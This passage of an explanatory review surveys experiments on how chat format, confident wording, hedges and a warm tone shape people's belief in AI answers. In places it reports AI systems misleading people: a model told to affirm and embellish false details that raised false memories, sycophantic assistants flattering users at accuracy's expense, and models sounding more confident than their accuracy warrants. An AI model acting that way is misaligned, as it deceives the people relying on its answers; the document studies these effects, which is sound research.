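Social presence, the sense of dealing with an intelligent being, may help explain why a conversation makes errors harder to notice. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to try to be truthful. If text that appears word by word feels like someone talking, readers may expect the same of a machine. That could be one way the good faith described in Levine's truth-default theory extends from people to chatbots.

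Anderl and colleagues asked participants, among other things, how much they had felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. On a seven-point scale, the chat format averaged 3.72 in the first experiment and 3.53 in the second, voice averaged 3.41 and 3.26, and the encyclopaedia averaged 2.49 and 2.56. The conversational formats created more social presence than the encyclopaedia, although even the chat stayed below the midpoint of 4.

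The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether this feeling could account for the higher credibility. For each feeling they measured, the analysis estimates how much the format changes it and how strongly it is associated with credibility when the format and the other feelings are held constant. Multiplying these two estimates gives the indirect effect through that feeling. The rest of the format's effect, which none of the measured feelings explain, is the direct effect.

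In the second experiment, the two conversational formats together scored about 0.8 points higher than the encyclopaedia on social presence and about 0.3 points lower on processing fluency. Suppose, using invented figures, that credibility rises by 0.1 for each point of social presence and by 0.3 for each point of fluency. The higher social presence then adds 0.08 to credibility, and the lower fluency subtracts 0.09. If conversational formats raise credibility by 0.20 in total, the direct effect is 0.21, so social presence and fluency together appear to explain none of the increase, even though each affects credibility.

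In the experiments, greater social presence raised credibility and lower fluency reduced it, as did lower enjoyment in the first experiment. Accounting for all three hardly reduced the direct effect, possibly because they cancelled out. Most of the lost fluency came from voice, which participants found harder to follow than either kind of text. Typed chat was about as easy to process as the encyclopaedia, so ease of reading is a poor explanation for its effect.

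Participants didn't report making less mental effort with the conversational formats either. This counts against the idea that a chat makes people read less carefully, although participants rated their own effort, and only at the end. Format also didn't measurably change how many people looked up the facts online. The researchers left the 94 people who did so out of the analysis.

Social presence is only a possible cause. Participants reported it after rating all the answers, so those who found the answers convincing may have credited the source with intelligence for that reason. The analysis also used credibility as its outcome rather than discernment, so it does not show that social presence made errors harder to notice. Anderl and colleagues suggest changing social presence directly, for instance by reminding encyclopaedia readers that people wrote the entries, or by giving the assistant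 a more mechanical voice.

### Trust in chatbots and belief in their answers

Participants in Anderl and colleagues' study rated encyclopaedias as the most trustworthy kind of source in general. Yet they had earlier given higher credibility ratings to answers from the conversational formats.

General trust in chatbots also seems to vary more with experience than belief in particular answers does. *Personality over Precision* reports a survey in which people who used both ChatGPT and Google every day rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.47 among those who used only Google daily. The daily users of both were also more willing to say they would prefer ChatGPT for being conversational despite incorrect or misleading information (3.48 versus 2.68). In the health experiment, however, frequent users rated the chat texts about the same as everyone else did. The two studies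 used different participants and questions, but it would be unwise to infer how someone will judge a given answer from their opinion of chatbots.

### Live conversation

Participants in the two main studies did not ask the questions themselves. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed them still images, and Anderl and colleagues played recordings of someone else's exchange. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in a real conversation, where social presence should be greater. Later experiments with live chatbots partly support this, but they measured false memories or changes of opinion instead of credibility.

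In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One group answered on an online form, another in a chat with a scripted bot that only asked the questions, and a third in a chat with a language model instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the camera question, the model confirmed the detail, added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention.

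In the memory test, people who had answered no misleading questions reported 10.8% of the five false details. The figure was 21.6% after the form, 26.8% after the scripted chat and 36.4% after the conversation with the language model. The form and the scripted chat did not differ significantly (p = .594), and a week later the figures were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 28.4%. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the chat window. The clear increase came with the language model, which agreed and elaborated, so the content changed as well as the format.

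Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, came closer to comparing static text with chat. Their 180 participants read a news-style article and then either read an AI summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot or did neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots mixed false details with the facts. People who talked to the misleading chatbot later recalled more false details as part of the article than those who read the misleading summary.

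In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the summary's effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and that the misleading chatbot also left people with fewer correct memories. However, each group had only 36 people, and a conversation is hard to match to a summary because the chatbot composed its replies as it went and could repeat a false detail several times. Repetition alone makes statements seem truer. To isolate the effect of the format, a study would need to have a live chatbot give one group fixed answers, some true and some false, while another group read the same answers on a page.

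Live conversation may be little better than static text at changing opinions. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared live exchanges with static messages, each from either a human or a bot, and found that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all four combinations. People's confidence in their views rose in every group except the one that read static messages from a bot. The researchers suggest that a well-organised message may already contain whatever would make a conversation persuasive.

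## Does a confident tone hide errors, and does hedging expose them?

Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on how it affects readers of AI answers. Five language models were given hidden instructions on how to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction asked for authoritative, persuasive answers and another for cautious, uncertain ones. A third asked for complex language, and a fourth for words a child would understand. A baseline set of answers was written without any of these instructions.

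This produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked the errors in them. A second group rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. None of these people saw the hidden instructions.

### Errors that readers missed in assertive answers

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of the baseline answers, 2.2% of the assertive ones and 7.1% of the cautious ones. Telling the model to sound sure of itself may have halved its errors, or the assertive answers may have contained just as many errors and people overlooked more of them.

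To decide between these explanations, Hosking and colleagues needed to estimate the real error rate in each style. They couldn't assume it stayed the same, because the instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. One model, told to answer cautiously when asked how to make sloe gin, wrote that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin. The researchers therefore checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error.

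| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for the baseline and 22 for assertive answers. Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained the most errors, although the researchers found the fewest in them. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Answers that misreported something in the user's request, such as the article to be summarised, showed a similar pattern.

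The evidence that people overlook more errors in assertive answers is stronger than the evidence that cautious answers contain fewer errors. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly over the five sets, each error rate is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 12.5% would be only four or five answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their marks as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. They left refusals out of these figures because the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

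Tone also explains only part of what the crowdworkers missed. Even in the baseline, they marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, which gave them little incentive to search for long.

Readers' general impression of an answer's quality may explain why cautious answers seemed wrong to them. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. People rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false. Readers may likewise judge a hesitant answer to be poor and then assume that it contains mistakes.

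Answers rated as more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The cause could run either way, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. The raters also scored how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, so an answer could score high because its quality made it persuasive. Still, if developers train models on such ratings, the models may learn to sound confident.

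### Confident wording with the same content

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone by swapping only a few words, which kept the content the same. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely" made the reasoning hedged, neutral or confident.

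When the reasoning was hedged, 50.4% of participants said it contained an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The difference between neutral and confident wording was statistically significant. Tone had no measurable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system.

These percentages include people who read sound reasoning, so they don't prove that confident wording hid real errors. Confident wording may have made people less inclined to report any error, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. But the drop was clearest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook some real flaws. Missing steps were also hard to notice in general. People reported an error in 39% of the chains with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction.

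People noticed fewer errors without agreeing more, but the expected increase in agreement is tiny. On flawed reasoning, people who missed the error rated their agreement 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who caught it. If confident wording makes 6.5% of readers miss an error they would otherwise have caught, average agreement should rise by only about 0.05 points. That is too small to detect in an experiment with 800 people, each judging one case.

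### Hedges in medical answers

A hedge is a phrase that signals uncertainty. In *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The questions were too hard for most laypeople to answer from memory, but participants could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Half of these answers were wrong.

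In two of the groups, half of the AI answers opened with a hedge in place of a plain "Yes" or "No". One group read first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other read impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

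| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement with the AI, improved accuracy and made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had no statistically significant effect on any of the three. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the AI, not in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Neither kind of hedge changed people's beliefs about how capable or honest the system was.

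The people who had no AI answered most accurately, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. The other groups would have had a better chance with a more reliable system.

Kim and colleagues also separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. Discernment (d') and response bias (c) can be calculated from their averages if participants who gave the AI's answer are counted as having accepted it.

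| Answers seen | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group: no hedge on this answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group: hedge on this answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group: no hedge on this answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group: hedge on this answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

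Within each group, hedging made people more doubtful of both right and wrong answers. Discernment hardly changed in the first-person group and fell in the impersonal group. Underreliance rose most clearly with impersonal hedges, which cut acceptance of right answers by almost 12 percentage points but also reduced overreliance by 15 points.

First-person hedges seem to have worked partly by making people wary of the whole system. Readers who saw these hedges accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% for readers who never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. People who think the AI is limited have a reason to doubt its other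 answers too. This explanation is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and each group had only about 100 people.

Hedging also led some people to consult other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty shown by the interface, as a score or as shaded words, on similar medical questions and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

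### When a hedge is informative

A hedge can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. Suppose readers know nothing about a subject and go by tone alone, accepting 90% of answers without a hedge and 50% of answers with one. The table shows what happens when a model hedges on different answers.

| Where the model hedges | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
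|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| At random | 30% | 30% | 78% | 78% |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 60% | 10% | 86% | 66% |
| Mostly on right answers | 10% | 60% | 66% | 86% |

Random hedging lowers belief in everything and leaves readers no better at telling true from false. Hedging mostly on wrong answers opens a gap of 20 points in the right direction, and hedging mostly on right answers opens the same gap in the wrong one. In general, let u and v be the shares of unhedged and hedged answers that readers accept, and let w and r be the shares of wrong and right answers that carry a hedge. Then

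right answers accepted = u − (u − v) × r

wrong answers accepted = u − (u − v) × w

difference = (u − v) × (w − r)

The difference is zero if readers ignore hedges, so that u equals v, or if the model hedges right and wrong answers equally often. Kim and colleagues designed their experiment to meet the second condition. Their participants could still become more accurate, because they could look things up and because the AI was wrong so often that doubting it helped.

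### How well real models place their hedges

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

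Without the detail, the models had to guess what the question was about, so they should have hedged more. In about a third of cases they asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, up from 39% with the full question. Yet they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%), and that difference could be due to chance.

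With the readers from the invented example, these hedging rates would reduce acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 points and of right answers by about 4. Whether the hedges help overall depends on how often the model is right. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the hedges would stop readers from accepting about 40 wrong answers and make them reject about 27 right ones. If 900 are right, readers would accept about 10 fewer wrong answers but reject 40 more right ones. Once the model is right more than about 69% of the time, the hedges would lead readers to reject more right answers than wrong ones. The more accurate a model is, the more precisely it has to target its hedges at wrong answers for them to help, unless doubtful readers check an answer before rejecting it.

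The AUROC is a common measure of how well hedges track errors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) calculated it for 2025 models answering short factual questions, counting a refusal as the least certain answer. GPT-5 scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62.

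Telling the models to hedge when they were unsure raised Claude Sonnet 4's score to 0.82 but GPT-5's only to 0.53. So some models could mark their doubtful answers fairly well, but only did so when asked. Asking for a confidence score does not solve the problem. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 30 models and finds that those trained to follow instructions often report higher confidence, while their confidence scores match their accuracy less well.

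An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on where the hedges are placed. The researchers, who knew the correct answers, added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%).

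In another condition, the AI's own measure of uncertainty determined where the hedges went. It flagged 29 incorrect turns and 13 correct ones, and people told correct from incorrect about as well as they had without hedges. Their acceptance of the errors that the hedges missed rose from 56% to 62%. If that small rise is real, people had begun to take a missing hedge as a sign that the AI was sure. A partly reliable warning can therefore expose some errors while making people more likely to accept the ones it misses. The formula above leaves out this harm because it treats u as fixed.

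### How strong a hedge sounds

Small changes of phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an AI answer according to its opening words:

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures go up in steps of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last phrases is far too large for that.

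This effect is also larger than any in Kim and colleagues' study, probably because of the task. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar one, a trivia game in which players saw a question and only the opening words of the AI's reply. Players gained points by relying on a right answer, lost points by relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up later. Because the answer was hidden, they had little but the wording to go on, whereas readers of a full answer about Venus can also consider its figures.

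Zhou and colleagues then varied how confident the AI sounded overall. Fifty people played with two AI agents that each used moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", in 20 replies. One agent sounded certain in its other 10 replies, and the other sounded unsure. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the agent that otherwise sounded certain. They seem to interpret a phrase like "I believe it's" by comparing it with the agent's other replies, so it signals doubt if those sound certain and confidence if they sound unsure.

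A plain statement sounds confident even without a word like "definitely." Zhou and colleagues left plain statements such as "The answer is" out of their game because earlier work had found that people nearly always rely on them. Readers would probably already take the plain answer in the Venus example as confident, so adding a phrase like "without question" would have less room to raise their belief.

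Very confident wording is not always the most persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident responses also moved people's ratings, but led fewer people to switch sides. Because the experiment measured attitude change, a larger effect is an improvement only when the AI is right.

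Participants also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, particularly when it expressed low confidence. Many of those who did had misread which side the AI was on. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" can therefore leave some readers mistaken about what the answer was, which is a simpler problem than raising too much or too little doubt.

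## Does a warm or friendly tone make people accept wrong answers?

A warm chatbot might answer the Venus question like this: "Amazing question! Yes, and isn't it delightful? Venus takes about 243 Earth days to turn once on its axis and only about 225 to orbit the Sun 🪐". Unlike a hedge, the praise, emotional words and emoji have no bearing on whether the figures are right. If they make people accept the answer, they probably do so by changing how people see the chatbot.

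### Six hard questions and a cheerful chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this on 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Each participant used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one throughout. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they opened.

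The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict. One was which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. The wrong answers were mistakes that often appear in search results, so a quick check could seem to confirm them.

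To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Each rewrite opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warmth of these answers at 5.66 out of 7, against 4.78 for the neutral ones. Because the neutral answers were already fairly warm, above the midpoint of 4, a colder comparison might have shown a larger effect.

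The main measure was agreement, meaning whether the participant chose the same option as the chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of warmth in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of agreeing.

| Chatbot's answers | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Right | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| All | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |

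Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with one from the warm chatbot. Each row comes from a separately fitted model, so the figure for all answers is not an average of the other two.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result is statistically significant, but the effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance. To show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong, they needed to test the interaction between warmth and correctness, which they did not do. The two estimates differ by only 0.06, and a rough calculation from their standard errors puts the margin of error on that difference at more than ±0.9. The data therefore provide no evidence that the effect is specific to wrong answers.

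The best interpretation is that warmth may have made people agree more in general, but even this is uncertain because the result for all answers was not statistically significant. The researchers tested the effect of warmth on agreement or accuracy in six models, and it was significant in only one. For wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% increase in the odds of agreeing to an almost fourfold increase.

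A general rise in agreement is mainly a change in response bias. Suppose people accept 80% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Applying the estimated effects to these invented figures gives about 89% and 67% for the warm chatbot. Discernment (d') falls only from 0.84 to 0.76, while response bias (c) moves from −0.42 to −0.83, a marked shift towards agreeing. Acceptance of wrong answers rises by more percentage points mainly because acceptance of right answers was already high.

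Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong (p = .347). Each question had four options, so participants could switch from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer without becoming less accurate. The estimated effect was a drop in accuracy, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real one.

The models also controlled for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which they reported after answering. If praise and emojis made the chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment would hide part of the effect of warmth. Perceived difficulty mattered far more than tone. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

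### Whether warmth discouraged checking

Yazan and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth did not measurably change whether participants checked its answers by sending it further messages, opening another AI tool or visiting an ordinary website. Checking was mostly a matter of personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

The researchers suggest instead that warmth sways people who have found conflicting sources and must still choose an answer. This is plausible, but they did not test whether warmth had more effect on people whose sources conflicted. They also call the influence subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven held it against the chatbot, and one said the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful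 and enthusiastic demeanor". But participants would also have had no reason to mention the tone if it hadn't influenced them, so the small number who did is weak evidence of a subconscious effect.

The participants may not be typical of chatbot users either. Most people who began the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to having to install the browser extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually relaxed about technology or willing to make an effort.

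### A warm assistant that was less persuasive

The same three researchers got a different result when they measured attitude change. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they answered both questions again.

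Every assistant used the same counterarguments. The warm versions added praise, greetings and emojis, much as in the earlier experiment. Some assistants also used contextualisation, framing the arguments in terms that mattered to the participant by using analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
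|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Neutral with contextualisation | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm with contextualisation | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain, neutral assistant shifted opinions most. After adjustment for participants' personality, AI literacy and chatbot use, warmth without contextualised arguments made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). With contextualised arguments, warmth raised persuasion by 4.0 points, but chance could easily explain that increase. Averaged over both groups, warmth had no detectable effect.

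Warmth seemed to work differently with and without contextualisation, and the interaction was statistically significant (p = .014). The researchers suggest that references to a person's background suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place coming from a neutral one. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

They also suggest that the warm version's praise may have made the assistant look as if it was trying to persuade, and that its emojis may have made it look less competent, as emoticons do in formal settings. Ratings of the assistant's honesty, integrity and lack of bias were highest for the neutral version (5.09 out of 7, against 4.87 for the warm one), but the conditions did not differ significantly. Processing fluency doesn't help to explain the result. The warm answers scored better on a standard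 readability formula (34 against 26 without contextualisation), so they should have been more persuasive if easier reading were the main influence.

Neither cue detectably changed decisions about the budget. With every assistant, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards. Each condition had about 70 initial approvers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

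*Personalized to Persuade* does not directly contradict the earlier experiment, because the experts and the assistant offered only opinions about an invented project, so there was no wrong answer to accept. But it shows that adding praise and emojis does not always make an AI more persuasive, even when people know nothing about the subject.

### Seeming likeable, seeming competent and being believed

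Tone often has a clearer effect on what people think of a chatbot than on whether they follow its advice. In another version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, 50 people played with two agents that were identical except that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. That increase was statistically significant but very small, given that players had almost nothing but the wording to go on.

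Players' reliance on the friendlier agent was most closely linked to how competent they thought it was. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) also found that tone affected perceived competence. Its 360 participants each talked for three minutes with one of eight chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each chatbot was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional.

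The eight bots differed clearly in how competent they seemed (p < .001) and less clearly in how much participants trusted them (p = .06). Pessimism lowered both ratings, but it lowered competence more (0.37 points) than trust (0.22 points). A rational style raised competence ratings by 0.36 points but did not significantly affect trust.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about warmth, because a bot can be hopeful about wildlife without being friendly to the user. Genç and colleagues also told the rational bots to cite statistics and the emotional ones to tell personal stories, so the statistics, rather than their tone, may explain some of the difference in perceived competence. The lack of a clear effect of authority on trust or perceived competence is weak evidence about authoritative language, because fewer than a quarter of people in a separate check recognised the optimistic, submissive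 bots as submissive.

Donations did not differ significantly between the eight bots (p = .07). If anything, people gave slightly more with the pessimistic bots, which they trusted less and considered less competent. But participants who trusted their bot more and thought it more competent gave more. People who already cared about wildlife may have both liked their bot better and given more, in which case raising trust through tone would not raise donations.

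Earlier work on human-like wording also found a correlation without showing a cause. Cohn and colleagues had a simulated language model introduce its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. But using "I" did not make it seem more human-like and had no overall effect on trust or accuracy ratings. It raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for those about careers. Participants may have stopped noticing the word because the same phrase introduced all 20 answers.

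Speech raised accuracy ratings but had no effect on ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness. So a cue can make particular answers seem more accurate without changing people's general opinion of the source, and a study that measured only trust would miss this effect.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that, across more than 2,000 interactions, a chatbot's warmth predicted how much people trusted it and how useful they found it, though neither is a judgement about whether its answers were true. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a friendly style, with phrases such as "Hey there", modestly affected how people saw the AI but did not change their judgements about social situations.

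Friendliness differs from sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares assistants with different levels of sycophancy. When users disputed answers to factual questions, an objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time and a strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. People still rated sycophantic assistants higher for respect and satisfaction, but changed their opinions no more often than with the objective one. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant has influenced someone.

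### Why people might doubt casual answers but follow warm ones

Yoo, Kang and Oh found that users often judged casual, human-like answers to be false, whereas people in *The Decision to Verify* seemed to agree more with a warm chatbot. Both findings are too uncertain to make this a serious contradiction, because the first has no reported effect size and the second is only just statistically significant. If both are real, there are at least three ways to reconcile them.

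The simplest is that casual and warm wording are different things. Slang can suggest carelessness, while praise suggests goodwill, and an answer can have either quality without the other:

| | Standard wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes. Venus takes about 243 Earth days to rotate and about 225 to orbit the Sun. | yep, about 243 Earth days to spin once and about 225 to get round the Sun |
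| Warm | What a wonderful question! Yes, Venus takes about 243 Earth days to rotate and about 225 to orbit the Sun. | ooh love this question!! yep, about 243 Earth days to spin once and about 225 to get round the Sun |

Real experiments don't separate the two so clearly. Yazan and colleagues told their warm chatbot to use "emojis and human-like language", and human-like language was part of what users doubted in Yoo, Kang and Oh's study. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) compared a chatbot that paid compliments with a neutral one that used a formal register, so praise and informality varied together.

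Researchers also disagree about what warmth is. The instructions for warm rewriting in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) call for a relaxed, informal style and ban emojis and most greetings. This is almost the opposite of the warm style in *The Decision to Verify*, so the two papers' results for "warm" chatbots need not match. None of these experiments varied casual wording and warmth separately, so they cannot show whether the difference between the two explains the conflicting results. Testing true and false versions of the four answers in the table would show whether it does.

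The tasks also differed. Judging a statement false requires only doubt, but rejecting a chatbot's suggestion in a multiple-choice test requires finding a better option. Suppose a participant thinks the chatbot's answer is 70% likely to be right in plain wording but only 40% likely in casual wording, with each of the other three options then at 20%. This person would say the casual answer was false if asked to judge it alone, but would still choose it in the multiple-choice test because every other option seems less likely.

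Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure matters. In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth alone changed how far people's confidence in the experts fell but had no detectable effect on their decisions. However, a yes-or-no decision is a less sensitive measure than a 100-point scale, so the two results could reflect the same small effect. The difference in tasks also explains only why people might agree with an answer they doubt, not why a warm tone would make them agree more often than a neutral one.

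Finally, people's expectations of chatbots may have changed. Yoo, Kang and Oh's study appeared online in 2024. Yazan and colleagues ran their experiment later, finishing before 29 November 2025, and their participants found even a chatbot given no style instructions fairly warm. Friendliness that once violated people's expectations of a machine could now meet them, which would make it more persuasive according to language expectancy theory.

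The later evidence doesn't fit this account well. *Personalized to Persuade* used a newer model and similar warm cues, and its participants also rated the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth. But warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. Age comparisons offer little support either. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,530 Americans aged 18 to 78. Participants aged 18 to 26 rated the answers as less accurate than older groups did, but speech and the word "I" had much the same effects at every age.

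Differences between generations are only a rough guide to changes over time, and neither cue is the same as praise or slang. To find out whether expectations have changed, researchers would need to ask new participants every year or two how they expect a chatbot to write, then show each group the same casual and warm answers.

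## Does AI-written prose seem truer than human prose?

Most experiments on tone, warmth and hedging compare one AI answer with another. Other studies compare AI text with human-written text, and in several of them readers found the AI text more believable. But the two usually differ in content as well as style, so it is hard to tell which difference readers responded to.

### Messages that felt easier to read

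*Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* reports four experiments comparing persuasive messages from GPT-4o with messages by lay writers. In the first two, readers found the AI messages easier to read, liked them more and rated them as more truthful. Yet the human messages were objectively easier to read. The preprint's abstract doesn't give the size of these differences or the number of participants.

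Objective reading ease normally comes from a formula based on the length of words and sentences. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

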